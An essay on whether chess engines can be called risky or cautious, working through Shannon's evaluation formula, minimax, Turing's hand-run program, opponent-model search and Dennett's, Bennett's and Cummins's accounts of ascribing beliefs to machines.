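# Can a chess program play riskily or cautiously if it has no concept of risk?

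## What it would mean for a chess program to take a risk

Players and spectators have long described chess engines, the programs that choose chess moves, in words made for human players, such as cautious, fearless and reckless. In *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, the former world champion Garry Kasparov (2018) wrote that AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, preferred positions that to his eye "looked risky and aggressive". He added that its style "reflects the truth" because no programmer's prejudices had gone into it.

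These two remarks seem to conflict. If AlphaZero was finding the best moves, it is hard to say what it was risking. Most engines also contain nothing labelled "risk". They compute a score for each move and play the move with the highest score. ChessBase's *creativity why it cannot be a machine property* presents the sceptical view that engines "have no concepts that they apply". On that view, "risky" may describe only how nervous the person watching feels. Still, people call some programs and moves risky and not others, so they seem to be noticing some difference.

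### A game without luck

Part of the difficulty is that chess leaves less room for risk than most games do. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), a paper on how a computer could play the game, the mathematician Claude Shannon pointed out that chess has no element of chance once the players have settled who moves first, and no hidden information, because both players see every move. It follows that every position belongs to one of three classes: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw.

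The proof in Maschler, Solan and Zamir's textbook *Game Theory* also assumes that the game must end after some finite number of moves. It works backwards from the final positions, where the result is known. A position one move earlier is won for the player to move if they can reach a position that is won for them, and lost if every available move leads to a position won for the opponent. Otherwise, both sides can hold a draw. Repeating this step eventually shows whether the starting position is won, lost or drawn. Nobody knows which it is, because the calculation is too long to carry out. Shannon put the number of possible continuations from the start at about 10^120, and a machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

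Shannon also imagined two players of unlimited intellect. They would look at the board, and then one would resign or they would agree to a draw. No move is a gamble for such players, because they know whether it keeps the result they can already force or leads to a worse one.

Risk in chess therefore has to come from the limits of the players. Simon and Schaeffer (1992), in *The game of chess*, wrote that chess is difficult computationally, and that playing well means making the best use of limited computing power, human or machine. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020), which compares the decisions of tournament professionals with those of engines, likewise starts from the premise that, because chess hides no information, whatever players do in it stems from "bounded rationality", the limits on what they can work out.

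In Fog of War chess, a variant in which players cannot see all of the opponent's pieces, strong play involves calculated risk-taking, according to *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025). Even good players will sometimes lose a piece to something they could not see. In ordinary chess both players can see the whole position, so a move is a gamble only for a particular player against a particular opponent.

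### Three senses of risk

Chess players use "risk" to mean at least three different things, and mixing them up causes much confusion about engines.

One sense of risk is variance, which is how widely the likely results of a move are spread between win and loss. If a loss counts as 0, a draw as ½ and a win as 1, then a move that always draws and a move that wins half the time and loses half the time both score ½ on average, but the second move's results are spread as widely as possible. A player who consistently prefers one of these moves to the other, despite their equal averages, has a risk attitude.

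In *Risk & Bluff in Chess*, the grandmaster Vladimir Tukmakov (2015) describes a case from the 1985 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Kasparov. In the sixteenth game Kasparov, who had sacrificed a pawn, had to decide on move 11 where to put a bishop. The cautious 11...Be7 offered decent chances of equality but no chance of winning. Kasparov chose the more active 11...Bc5, which Tukmakov calls ambitious but risky. Karpov had a strong answer, missed it and lost. The spread of possible results in such a case comes from what the opponent might do. *Risk-taking in adversarial games*, an analysis of more than a billion online games, builds on that fact by tying the riskiness of a decision to the variance of the opponent's possible responses.

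Uncertainty, by contrast, is the chance that the player's own judgement of a move is wrong. The Austrian master Rudolf Spielmann (2015) based his classification of sacrifices on it in *The Art of Sacrifice in Chess*, a revised edition of a book from the 1930s. In what he called a sham sacrifice, the player gives up a piece but can calculate exactly how to regain the material. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Nc3 Bc5, White can play 4.Nxe5, taking a pawn with a knight that Black can capture. If Black captures it, the pawn move 5.d4 attacks a bishop and a knight together, and White wins one of them back. Spielmann saw no risk in this and compared it to a good business deal. In a real sacrifice, the player cannot calculate the consequences and has to rely on judgement. His examples include the Muzio Gambit, a line of the King's Gambit in which a black pawn attacks White's knight on move 4. White castles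 instead of moving the knight, giving it up to get the other pieces out quickly. If the attack fails, White will most probably lose because of the missing knight.

The remaining sense is speculation, which means playing a move that fails against the best reply in the hope that the opponent will miss it. P. Jansen wrote about "speculative play" against humans in a 1990 book chapter. JBNielsen recalls in *Human killer engine*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, that the chapter covered traps and swindles. The Stafford Gambit is a popular example. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nf6 3.Nxe5 Nc6 4.Nxc6 dxc6, Black is a pawn down without enough compensation, and careful play leaves White clearly better. But if White continues 5.d3 Bc5 6.Bg5, which looks natural because it pins a knight against the queen, Black replies 6...Nxe4. If White then takes the queen, 7...Bxf2+ 8.Ke2 Bg4 is checkmate. Mikhail Tal,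 a world champion famous for speculative play, remarked that a player who wants to show the opponent that 2×2=5 must still know that it makes 4. Tukmakov uses the remark as an epigraph.

Tal's remark separates speculation from uncertainty. Someone who plays the Stafford Gambit with full knowledge of the theory has no doubts about the move, only about how the opponent will respond. A player making one of Spielmann's real sacrifices is unsure about the move itself, which may be the best on the board even though the player can't prove it. Variance need not accompany either speculation or uncertainty. A quiet move in an unfamiliar position, for example, may be hard to judge and still lead to a draw nearly every time.

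Observers who differ in how well they calculate will also disagree about whether a move is risky. In a 1907 match game against Frank Marshall, the world champion Emanuel Lasker played 18.Qg4+, which his contemporaries and later commentators considered extremely risky. Tukmakov's engine ranks it as the strongest move and shows no particular danger in it. The move was sound, and it looked speculative because the commentators were uncertain about its consequences.

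*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a study of what human players can learn from AlphaZero, contains the same ambiguity. When AlphaZero moves its queen to the corner with 31.Qa1, the study describes it as taking on more risk than humans do, then explains that it takes on less risk because it calculates more deeply and assesses the position more accurately. These statements contradict each other if "risk" has a single meaning. They are consistent if the move looks dangerous to people but AlphaZero is less likely to have misjudged it. That interpretation concerns uncertainty and leaves open whether the move raises or lowers variance.

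### How a program picks a move

To tell whether any of these three senses has a counterpart inside an engine, we have to look at what the engine computes. Shannon's design is the simplest to examine, and its main parts remained standard for decades.

Since no program can search to the end of the game, it needs a way to judge unfinished positions. Shannon's answer was an evaluation, a number that indicates how good a position is for one side. His illustrative formula amounts to working out a total for each side and subtracting Black's from White's. The total for one side is

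total = 200K + 9Q + 5R + 3(B + N) + P − ½W + M/10

K, Q, R, B, N and P count a side's pieces and pawns. W counts its weak pawns (doubled, backward or isolated), and M is mobility, the number of legal moves it has. Shannon left room for further terms. The king is weighted at 200 so that checkmate outweighs everything else. If White has given up a knight for a pawn and has ten more legal moves than Black, with everything else level, the sum is −3 + 1 + 1 = −1, so White is worse by about a pawn. With another ten legal moves, White would break even. The formula has no separate term for a sacrifice.

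A program that only evaluated positions would play poorly, because it would ignore the opponent's replies. Shannon therefore combined evaluation with minimax, which means finding the worst outcome the opponent can force after each move and choosing the move where that outcome is best. His diagram shows White with three possible moves and Black with three possible replies to each. The program evaluates the nine resulting positions. Black wants a low score, so the program keeps only the lowest score for each White move, which is +1 for the first, −7 for the second and −6 for the third. White wants a high score, so the program plays the first move. A deeper search works back from the final positions to the current one, taking the lowest score wherever Black chooses and the highest wherever White does.

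Minimax scores each move by its worst outcome and discards how the other outcomes were spread and how hard the opponent's best reply would be to find. If one of Black's two weaker replies to the second move cost Black a queen, the second move would still count as −7. A fourth move whose worst outcome was also +1, but after which two of Black's three replies lost immediately, would tie with the first move, although most players would much prefer the fourth against a human opponent.

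Preparing for the worst does not by itself make minimax cautious. With a perfect evaluation (+1 for a won position, 0 for a drawn one, −1 for a lost one), it plays perfectly and wins every won position, including those where the only winning move gives away the queen. Even with Shannon's rough formula, the program sacrifices freely. He noted that it will give up a queen if the mate or the gain of material that follows falls "within its computing limits". These are sham sacrifices in Spielmann's terms, even if they look heroic to the opponent.

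With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and three moves by each side give about a billion. Computing limits therefore force the program to stop searching at some depth, called its horizon, and rely on its evaluation. If it stops halfway through an exchange of queens, it counts White as a queen ahead, even though Black is about to take back. Shannon wanted programs to evaluate only quiet positions for this reason, but that doesn't prevent all such errors. *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) introduced the term "horizon effect" for errors that arise when the evaluation interacts with the rule for ending the search. Suppose a program's bishop is trapped and will be lost within the depth of the search. By giving away a pawn first, the program can delay the loss of the bishop until just past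 the horizon. The evaluation still counts the bishop, so the program scores the line as losing only a pawn. On the next move the bishop is still trapped, and the program may give up something else to delay its loss again. A spectator could easily mistake this for recklessness, when the program has only miscounted what it will lose.

### What "it plays cautiously" might claim

Someone who says that an engine plays cautiously could be describing only its moves in a particular game. For example, the engine may have chosen lines with little variance or avoided sacrifices that it could not calculate to the end. Anyone with the record of the game and a way of measuring risk can check this description without knowing how the engine works.

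Usually people mean something more lasting, a disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain conditions. A cautious player is cautious before the game starts, just as glass is fragile while it sits on the shelf. One game isn't enough to show that an engine has such a disposition. It has to prefer the safer of two equally good moves in new positions and against other opponents, and the preference should not vanish when the engine has more time to search. But calling an engine cautious doesn't specify what causes the preference. Spielmann's timid player avoids real sacrifices because the risk makes him uneasy. An engine whose formula valued knights and bishops very highly might avoid many of the same sacrifices without any unease.

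The boldest reading is that the machine plays safe because some internal state registers the danger. Human games show how poorly moves can reveal such a state. Tukmakov reports that Kasparov and his team had overlooked the strong reply to 11...Bc5 in their preparation, though the move looks like a textbook bluff because Kasparov played it with a confident air and his opponent believed him. In a 2012 game against Magnus Carlsen, Fabiano Caruana gave up a rook for a bishop in a difficult endgame and went on to win. That also looked like a bluff, but Caruana later said he had thought the position gave him real counterplay. Tukmakov left both games out of his main collection because outward signs of bluff do not establish what the player had in mind. He ideally wanted signed confirmation from the players.

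Programmers can inspect an engine's internal states to look for a representation of risk. Here, that means a state that stands for risk and that the engine uses as such in choosing what to do. A number that rises and falls with the danger of a position but only appears on a display for spectators doesn't qualify, because the engine would choose the same moves without it. To stand for risk, the state must also track risk itself, not just something that happens to coincide with it, across positions where risk and the average result don't rise and fall together.

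What an engine would need to meet the definition also depends on the sense of risk. For variance, it would need something that distinguishes a certain draw from an even chance of winning or losing. For uncertainty, it would need an estimate of how far its own evaluation might be off. Merely having an evaluation that might be off is not enough, since that is true of every engine with a search horizon. For speculation, it would need some model of an opponent who makes mistakes, which plain minimax lacks because it assumes the best reply every time.

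Some cases are less clear. Shannon thought a programmer could build chess maxims into an evaluation, including the rule that an exposed king is a weakness until the endgame. An engine with a penalty for exposed kings will keep its own king sheltered and avoid some of the wild positions that a nervous human would avoid. The code shows that this penalty is a number based on open lines or missing pawns around the king, but it is harder to tell from the code whether the number represents danger.

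## 1950 to the mid-1990s: how search programs acquired a playing style

Shannon thought a programmer could very easily change a chess machine's "style" by altering some of the numbers in its evaluation and search. Placing high values on positional weaknesses would produce a positional player, which manoeuvres for small, lasting advantages. Searching more closely through forced lines, where checks and captures leave the opponent few replies, would produce a combination player, which looks for sacrifices and tactical blows.

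A small calculation with his formula shows how little it takes. Suppose White has two possible moves. Move X wins a pawn but leaves White with six fewer legal moves. Move Y gives up a pawn and leaves White with eight more. Nothing else differs. Shannon's rough estimate was that each legal move is worth 0.1 of a pawn. Doubling that figure reverses the choice:

| Weight on mobility | Score of X | Score of Y | Move played |
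|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 | −1 + 0.8 = −0.2 | X |
| 0.2 | 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 | −1 + 1.6 = +0.6 | Y |

The program collects pawns when the weight is below 1/7, or about 0.14, and gives them up for activity when it is above. A spectator would probably call the second version bolder, but that version scores Y as better by 0.8 of a pawn, and nothing in its calculation marks Y as a gamble. The same change also makes the program turn down the pawn that X wins, a choice many spectators would call prudent.

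The spectator has still noticed a real disposition, since a program with the higher weight will trade pawns for mobility in position after position, against any opponent. That disposition is less closely connected with risk. Sacrificing pawns for mobility may well lead to wilder games with more wins and losses, but the programmer could set the weight at 0.2 without knowing whether it does, and the program would play the same moves either way.

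Shannon also suggested choosing randomly between moves of nearly equal value, so that an opponent who had won once could not win again by repeating the game. Someone who saw the program play a quiet move one day and a sacrifice the next might think its mood had changed.

### Turing's paper machine

In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing and the economist David Champernowne devised a set of rules for playing chess that beat Champernowne's wife, a beginner. Turing described a chess program in a 1953 essay, which *The Essential Turing* (2004) reprints. No computer could run the program yet, so he worked out its moves by hand in two games, which History of Information's *Turing Plays the First Programmed Chess Game on Paper* dates to 1952.

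Turing's piece values were much like Shannon's, but he divided White's total by Black's instead of subtracting. He did this because subtraction gives a player who is ahead no reason to exchange pieces. If White has 30 points and Black has 25, the ratio is 1.2. If each side then loses a rook, worth 5, the totals are 25 and 20 and the ratio rises to 1.25. If White is behind by 25 to 30, the same exchange lowers the ratio from 0.83 to 0.80. The program therefore favors exchanges when it is ahead and avoids them when it is behind. When chess players do the same, we would call it managing risk.

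The rules also included a penalty for an exposed king. The program imagined a queen on the king's square, took the square root of the number of moves that queen could make, and subtracted the result. The penalty was 1 point if the queen had one move and 3 points if it had nine. Like mobility and castling, it only decided between moves that came out level on material as far as the program looked ahead, so no amount of mobility could make up for a lost pawn. Turing's program would therefore have played X over Y whatever weight these terms had.

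In the game that Turing printed, his program lost to a weak player in 29 moves, and he annotated its play with some sarcasm. When it took a rook's pawn while Black's pieces closed in on its king, he wrote "Fiddling while Rome burns". Near the end it captured two pawns with check, first with its bishop and then with its rook. Black recaptured both times and mated on the next move. The checks only pushed the mate beyond the program's search for a move or two, though they look like a desperate last attack. This is much like the horizon effect that Berliner described twenty years later.

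The program was also defenceless against forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once. Turing knew this and left the flaw in, remarking that some flaws must be "accepted as a risk". He could accept that risk because he could weigh the trouble of improving the rules against the harm a fork might do. His program allowed a fork on move 15 without weighing any risk, because the fork did not appear in its calculations.

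Turing called the whole system "a caricature of my own play". He had based it on an analysis of his own thinking at the board and found that its oversights resembled his, so any personality people recognised in its moves might have been his own.

### Is minimax cautious?

Minimax itself can seem cautious, whatever weights the programmer chooses, because it judges each move by the worst outcome that can follow. Suppose Black has three replies to each of two White moves. The replies to move P are worth +1, +2 and +2 to White, and the replies to move Q are worth −7, +9 and +10. Minimax plays P, although Q has the higher average, 4 against about 1.7.

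Whether this is caution depends on Black. If Black is certain to find the best reply, Q just leads to −7, and White gives up nothing by avoiding it. A gambler would play P too. If Black may go wrong, then Q really is a gamble, and a player who declines it despite the better average may well be cautious. (Only "may", because evaluations are not results. Shannon pointed out that a queen's advantage can be an easy win and a pawn's advantage a very difficult one, so an average of evaluations is only a rough guide to winning chances.)

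Changing the opponent could help show why a player chose P, which the choice alone does not. A player who chose P only because they expected the best reply should switch to Q on learning that Black is a beginner who misses most tactics. A timid player might still choose P. A plain minimax program can't take the opponent's skill into account, so it plays P against beginners and champions alike.

Assuming that the opponent will always find the best reply can even make a program look reckless. In his thesis, *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*, Jansen (1992) mentions programs that gave up material for no apparent reason. They were avoiding a checkmate that their opponents could not possibly have found.

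Minimax also makes no allowance for the program's own mistakes. On the program's turns it takes the highest score available, so a position with one saving move and twenty losing ones gets the same score as a position where every move is as safe as that one. Most people would be nervous about depending on a single move. Doing so carries some risk for the program too, since its evaluation of that move may be wrong.

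*Nosce Hostem*, Donkers's 2003 thesis on programs that model their opponents, describes how Slagle and Dixon tried to allow for this uncertainty in 1970. They added a bonus to positions where the program had several good moves of similar value and subtracted a penalty where the opponent did. This helps somewhat, because a program with several good moves depends less on any one judgement. In kalah, a game in which players move stones between pits, their method beat ordinary minimax by an average of 0.21 stones. Searching one move deeper improved minimax's result by 1.61 stones.

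### Programs that expect mistakes

Turing had already noted that perfect play is "not very appropriate" against a weak opponent, whose mistakes a player ought to exploit. To exploit them, a program has to stop assuming that its opponent will always make the best reply.

In a model that Reibman and Ballard proposed in 1983, and that Donkers also describes, the opponent usually plays the best reply but sometimes plays a worse one. Lower-ranked replies are less likely, and a single number sets how fast the probability falls. At 0.5, each reply is half as likely as the one ranked above it, so the probabilities for three replies are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Move P from the earlier example is then worth about 1.4 and move Q exactly 0. At 0.2, which describes a weaker opponent, P is worth 1.6 and Q is worth 2.7, so the program plays Q. It would look more daring to an observer, but only its estimate of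 the opponent has changed. It plays for the best average in both cases, so it has no risk attitude in either.

Jansen, who belonged to the team behind the chess computer Deep Thought, worked out when it pays to play a worse move on purpose. He considered a program that knows the true value of every position and can partly predict the opponent's mistakes. It should choose the worse move only when it predicts that the opponent will answer that move wrongly and would answer the better move correctly. Even then, the opponent's mistake has to cost more than the program gave up. For an opponent who goes wrong half the time, the condition is

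cost of the opponent's mistake ÷ cost of the program's concession > 1 / (1 − 2ε)

where ε is the chance that a prediction is wrong. If the predictions are always right, the mistake only has to cost more than the concession. If a quarter of them are wrong, it has to cost more than twice as much. As ε approaches one half, the predictions become no better than coin tosses and no mistake is large enough.

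Speculation of this kind works best against players of middling strength, because strong players make few mistakes and very weak ones make them after any move. The program can also speculate without playing a worse move. When two moves are equally good, it can choose the one that the opponent is more likely to answer badly, as long as its predictions are better than chance. A spectator could easily think that the program likes risk.

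Jansen tested the idea on the endgame of king and queen against king and rook, which the side with the queen can usually win, though people find it hard. A database gave the exact number of moves to a win with best play, so he could measure how many moves each error added. In 24 games by masters and grandmasters, the player with the queen made a mistake about every third move, and the average mistake added a little over two moves. Jansen's program defended with the rook. It used common rules of thumb to estimate how hard each position would be for its opponent, and it could choose a move that allowed a faster win if the resulting position seemed hard enough for the opponent to play.

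An early version, which could concede up to three moves at a time, did no better than a random choice among the best moves. Overall, Jansen (1993) found that speculative play led people to make more and larger errors than optimal play did. The test suited speculation unusually well, because the program knew the true value of every position and was losing anyway.

Iida, Uiterwijk and colleagues (1993) proposed a more general approach, called opponent-model search. The program has two evaluations, its own and one it attributes to the opponent. On the opponent's turns, it uses the opponent's evaluation to predict the reply, then its own to score where that reply leads. Carmel and Markovitch developed the same method independently that year.

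In an example from Donkers, one move guarantees the program a score of 7. A second move allows two replies, which the program scores at 8 and 6, so minimax values that move at 6 and chooses the first. But the opponent scores the same two replies at 6 and 7, respectively. Since the opponent wants a low score, it should choose the reply that the program scores at 8, so opponent-model search chooses the second move.

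This means that the program could do worse than the 7 it had in hand, and Iida, Uiterwijk and colleagues (1994) turned to that danger in a follow-up paper. They defined risk as the amount by which the program falls short of its minimax score if it relies on its prediction and the opponent in fact judges positions just as the program does. In the example that is 7 − 6 = 1. The possible gain is the amount by which a correct prediction beats minimax, here 8 − 7 = 1. One of their strategies looks for the largest possible gain and considers risk only to break ties. Another puts the smallest risk first. A balanced strategy picks the move with the highest value of

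possible gain / (risk + δ)

where δ is a number that sets the balance. Take a move with a possible gain of 3 and a risk of 4, and another with a possible gain of 1 and a risk of ½. With δ at 1, they score 0.60 and 0.67, so the program chooses the safer move. With δ at 5, they score 0.33 and 0.18, and it chooses the riskier one.

A program that followed this rule would come much closer to taking risks than Shannon's or Turing's. It would contain a number that represents the risk of speculation and affects which move it plays, and δ would control how much that risk counts. The number does not measure variance or account for uncertainty at all.

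That omission matters in practice. An article in ERCIM News warns that opponent-model search tends to choose positions that the program overrates, even when its model of the opponent is correct. Suppose the position that the program scored as 8 is really worth 3. The opponent was then right to go there, and the program has given up 7 for 3, losing 4 when it had estimated its risk at 1.

Donkers points out that Iida and colleagues did not say how to carry out their risk strategies efficiently. The evidence for opponent-model search is also modest. In *Strategies Anticipating a Difference in Search Depth using Opponent-Model Search*, Gao, Iida and colleagues had a program deliberately choose inferior lines to exploit an opponent that searched less deeply. In the board game Othello, this gained at most 4 per cent over minimax, even though the program had the opponent's exact evaluation function.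 Donkers had considered opponent-model search promising, but concluded that its applicability was "clearly less than expected".

As of 2003, Donkers knew of no tournament program that used it. The makers of Hiarcs and Gambit Tiger 2.0 said their programs made truly speculative sacrifices, but they had not published their methods. Users could make programs such as Chessmaster and Crafty play more aggressively or defensively by adjusting the evaluation parameters, as Shannon had suggested in 1950.

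## 1971 to 1999: philosophers on the program that "gets its queen out early"

Someone who sets Crafty to play defensively knows which numbers make it do so, but its opponent usually doesn't and has to guess its next move some other way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett started from that guess in developing a theory about beliefs and desires. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do, which he called stances.

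From the physical stance, we predict what the machine will do from the state of its hardware and the laws of nature. A technician could in principle follow the electricity from the keyboard through the circuits to the printed move. This would take an enormous amount of work, but we can predict a breakdown only from the physical stance. From the design stance, we assume that each part works as designed and predict what the machine will do on that basis. Anyone who followed Turing's rules without error could predict his program's reply to any move this way. From the intentional stance, we treat the machine as a rational agent with certain information and goals, and predict that it will do what such an agent ought to do.

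Dennett thought that the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent's best hope was to look for the strongest move and expect the computer to play it. This works only if the machine runs as designed and the design is good enough to find strong moves. The prediction also depends on the goals and information the opponent attributes to the machine. Dennett's list of weighted goals included checkmate, winning pieces and defence. The information might include that the machine's opponent can't see four moves ahead.

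He wrote that we arrive at the same predictions whether we call them beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots", and he did not say that the computer really has beliefs. Taking up the intentional stance is a pragmatic decision, and a player can always refuse and "accept its checkmates". The same person can, without contradiction, use the intentional stance when playing the machine, the design stance when improving it and the physical stance when repairing it.

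If this is right, whether an engine is really cautious matters less than whether calling it cautious helps anyone predict its moves. But Dennett warned that a successful prediction from the intentional stance neither confirms nor refutes any particular account of how the machine works inside, because the prediction didn't rely on one. An opponent who keeps correctly predicting that an engine will play safe therefore still doesn't know whether any state inside it represents danger.

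### The queen and the bar code

Dennett gave his best-known chess example a few years later. The designer of one chess program had complained to him about a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Beginners make the same mistake. The queen is so valuable that it has to run from almost any attack, and the opponent brings out pieces while attacking it. The remark was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet the program contained nothing close to the sentence "I should get my queen out early".

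In 1971 the opponent was supposed to expect the program to make good moves, but here the designer was predicting a bad one. The intentional stance can predict bad moves because it allows for misinformation. If the program thinks queens belong in the middle of the board on move 4, putting one there is sensible. We predict the mistake by ascribing one false belief to the program and treating everything else as rational.

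In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) addressed whether such a belief is more than a manner of speaking. He proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. His examples were pictures made of 900 dots each. A computer printed them in rows of ten black dots, ten white dots, ten black dots and so on, which produced five black bars, and then added varying amounts of random noise. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there is little noise, sending "ten black, ten white, and so on" with a list of the exceptions takes far fewer. In the noisiest picture, the exceptions use up the whole saving, and the pattern is gone even though the same program printed it.

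We can apply this to a playing style. Suppose an engine chooses 200 times between two moves of about equal strength, one quieter than the other. Listing its choices takes 200 bits. If it took the quieter move 180 times, an efficient encoding needs only about 94 bits, plus a few to state the rule. If it took the quieter move 120 times, the encoding needs about 194 bits, which saves very little. "It prefers quiet moves" therefore describes a real pattern in the first record and almost nothing in the second. This holds whatever the engine's program contains, but the observer must be able to tell which move is quieter before seeing which one the engine plays. Otherwise "quiet" just means "whatever it played", and the description saves nothing.

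Dennett's own chess example in that paper uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. The grid can in principle hold a working computer, so it can hold one that plays chess against itself. An observer who realised that it was playing chess could predict White's next move by looking for the best one, and would often be right. Without realising this, the observer would have to follow a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps.

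Dennett also accepted that two different patterns can be real in the same data. He imagined two people, Brown and Jones, who bet on what a third person will do. They describe her beliefs differently and sometimes disagree about what she will do next, yet both make money. In some such cases, Dennett thought, no deeper fact makes one of them right. Likewise, one spectator might describe an engine as cautious and another as greedy for material, and both might make money betting on its moves.

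### Is there anything left for "cautious" to predict?

Predicting the chess program in the Game of Life takes far less computation if we expect it to make good moves, but good moves show very little style. Karpov and Kasparov would both have taken a queen that an opponent left hanging. Players differ when several moves are about equally good, or when they miss the best one. The intentional stance has trouble in these same cases. Dennett admitted in 1971 that it may fail when the machine's goals and information do not determine a single best move. In a footnote to the later paper, he estimated that in chess it can usually rule out only ninety per cent of the legal moves.

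In a typical position with 30 legal moves, asking what a rational player would do narrows the opponent's prediction to three. If all 30 were equally likely, identifying the right one would take 4.9 bits of information, and identifying it among the last three takes 1.6. The question therefore provides about two thirds of the information the opponent needs to predict the move. A word like "cautious" is useful only if it helps provide the rest.

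An observer taking the intentional stance can treat caution as a goal, by supposing that the engine gives more weight to defence than to winning pieces. But the observer can find those weights only by looking at the engine's past play. The observer can also treat caution as a regular mistake, like bringing the queen out early. Dennett himself said that as we find more and more departures from rationality, we end up back at the design stance. Either way, the observer is predicting that the engine will keep playing as it has before, and assuming that it is rational no longer helps. Saying that it plays cautiously begins to resemble saying that a car pulls to the left, which is true and useful to the driver even though the car isn't trying to go left.

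The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who was broadly on Dennett's side, argued for a further requirement in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993). He held that we may use words for thoughts and wants only where they unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A sea animal might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. We don't need to say that it wants food, since one stimulus and one movement cover everything it does. Another animal might dig, chase, climb and wait in response to all sorts of sights and smells. These situations have only one thing in common, which is that in each the animal can do something to get food, or the situation closely resembles one in which it can. Saying that the animal wants food picks out that common feature and supports predictions such as "it will go after that rabbit somehow". Bennett thought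 people rightly lost patience with Dennett for being willing to take the intentional stance even towards a thermostat.

An engine with a large penalty for open lines near its own king keeps the pawns in front of the king at home and declines to capture a pawn if doing so would open a file there. "It keeps lines near its king closed" describes all of this behavior. Calling the engine cautious describes it too, but adds only some bad predictions, such as that the engine will exchange queens when it is ahead.

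A different engine might exchange queens when ahead, return an extra piece to stop an attack, and repeat moves when the position gets too tangled, all in cases where a sharper move was just as good on average. Each choice narrows the spread between winning and losing, though the choices have no piece, square or type of move in common. Like "wants food" for the second animal, "cautious" groups the choices and suggests that the engine will also act to reduce a kind of danger it hasn't met before.

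Bennett's test requires a rival description that covers just the episodes in question. "It plays the move with the highest score" doesn't make every engine fail the test, because it covers wild attacks as well as timid retreats and so doesn't identify what the retreats have in common. The rule about lines near the king does identify this, which is why it makes "cautious" redundant for the first engine.

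Bennett used the same reasoning to decide between two descriptions. When a monkey gives a warning cry, it may want its companions to believe that a leopard is near, or it may only want them to climb a tree. To find out, we need cases in which the cry would not send them up trees but would get them to use the information in some other way. Caution and greed are just as hard to tell apart in ordinary games, since both lead an engine to avoid sacrifices. They lead to different moves when the safe choice means giving up material. Suppose an engine can give up a pawn to reach a certain draw, or keep the pawn and face an even chance of winning or losing. A cautious engine gives up the pawn, while a merely greedy one keeps it. A few dozen positions like this would probably show whether an engine is cautious or merely greedy, though Dennett may be right that some disagreements like the one between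 Brown and Jones have no answer.

Bennett also recommended separating statements such as "it believes that the queen is in danger" from the question of whether there are items called beliefs. The statements could be sound even if the noun "belief" is misleading. "It plays cautiously" could be sound in the same way, even if the engine contains no separate thing that is its caution.

### Three ways to build a cautious program

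The philosopher Robert Cummins agreed that remarks like the one about the queen are useful, but thought Dennett worried too little about how they relate to what is in the machine. In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) began by arguing that we should look at what the machine constructs while the program runs, rather than at the program's text. The programmer might write only that in certain circumstances the machine should aim to bring out its highest-rated piece. If those circumstances arise early in the game, the machine constructs the goal of bringing out the queen, although the programmer never mentioned queens. Cummins called this case boring because anyone can find the goal in the machine. He was interested in machines that behave as if they had such a goal but never construct it. He argued that these machines can contain the information without any state that expresses it.

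This can happen because of the order in which a program does things, which Cummins called control-implicit information. For example, a program that looks for faults in electrical circuits might always test the power supply before the capacitors. Once it is checking capacitors, it has the information that the power supply works, even if it hasn't stored that fact. In his chess version, the program considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move with the others. It will still keep turning to the queen too soon if the programmer wrote the evaluation with later stages of the game in mind and made it reward aggressive moves, because few early moves with lesser pieces will score well enough.

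A cautious program of this kind might look at quiet moves first and consider sacrifices only if no quiet move scores above −0.5. If its best quiet move scores +0.2, it plays that move without evaluating a sacrifice that would have scored +1.5. If its best quiet move scores −0.8, it considers sacrifices and may well play one. Spectators would say that it is careful until it gets desperate. When it starts to examine sacrifices, it has the information that no quiet move is good enough, but no state in it stands for risk. The programmer may have chosen this order only to save time.

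Cummins also called information domain-implicit when it lies partly in the surroundings. He could write directions to his house that list only turns and intersections to count. The directions don't state where he lives, and nobody could work it out from them without a map or a walk, but they lead to the right house because of how the streets are laid out. Similarly, a chess program might use poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit until it can protect its knights only by bringing out its queen. Cummins remarked that if anyone has the goal of getting the queen out, it is the opponent.

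We could try to get caution this way by giving a program a small bonus for offering exchanges, because it can search further ahead with fewer pieces on the board. If its opponents accept, the pieces disappear and many games end in quiet draws. If they always decline, each offer drives a piece back while the program's own pieces advance, leaving its king with few defenders, and the games get wild. The same program is cautious against some opponents and not others, so its caution is hardly the lasting disposition that people usually mean.

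The simplest case is a rule that the machine follows without representing it. Suppose the program contains the instruction "if it is early in the game, bring out the queen". The programmer certainly believed that this was good advice, but Cummins denied that the machine believes it. A rubber band stretches when pulled without storing and consulting the rule "if pulled, stretch", and the machine likewise just carries out its instruction. (The instruction may be written on a disk, but the interpreter, the separate system that runs the program, reads it there.) Cummins thought a belief must at least be represented in the running system, be available as a premise in reasoning, and be open to assessment against evidence.

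A cautious version might contain the instruction "if two moves score within a tenth of a pawn of each other, play the one that leaves fewer captures on the board". The program can't doubt this rule, notice that following it has led to fewer wins, or infer anything further from it, such as that it should offer a draw. So by Cummins's standards, the program does not think that it should play safe.

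This verdict applies only to the rule. To follow it, the program has to count the possible captures, store the number and compare it with another, so the number exists while the program runs and affects which move it plays. If the number of captures tracked the spread of likely results closely enough, the program would represent risk but merely execute the rule that makes it cautious. Saying that an engine "has no concept of risk" could therefore mean that it doesn't represent risk or that it doesn't represent its rule for handling risk. Similarly, a program using the strategies of Iida and colleagues would represent the risk of speculation but merely execute the rule for weighing it.

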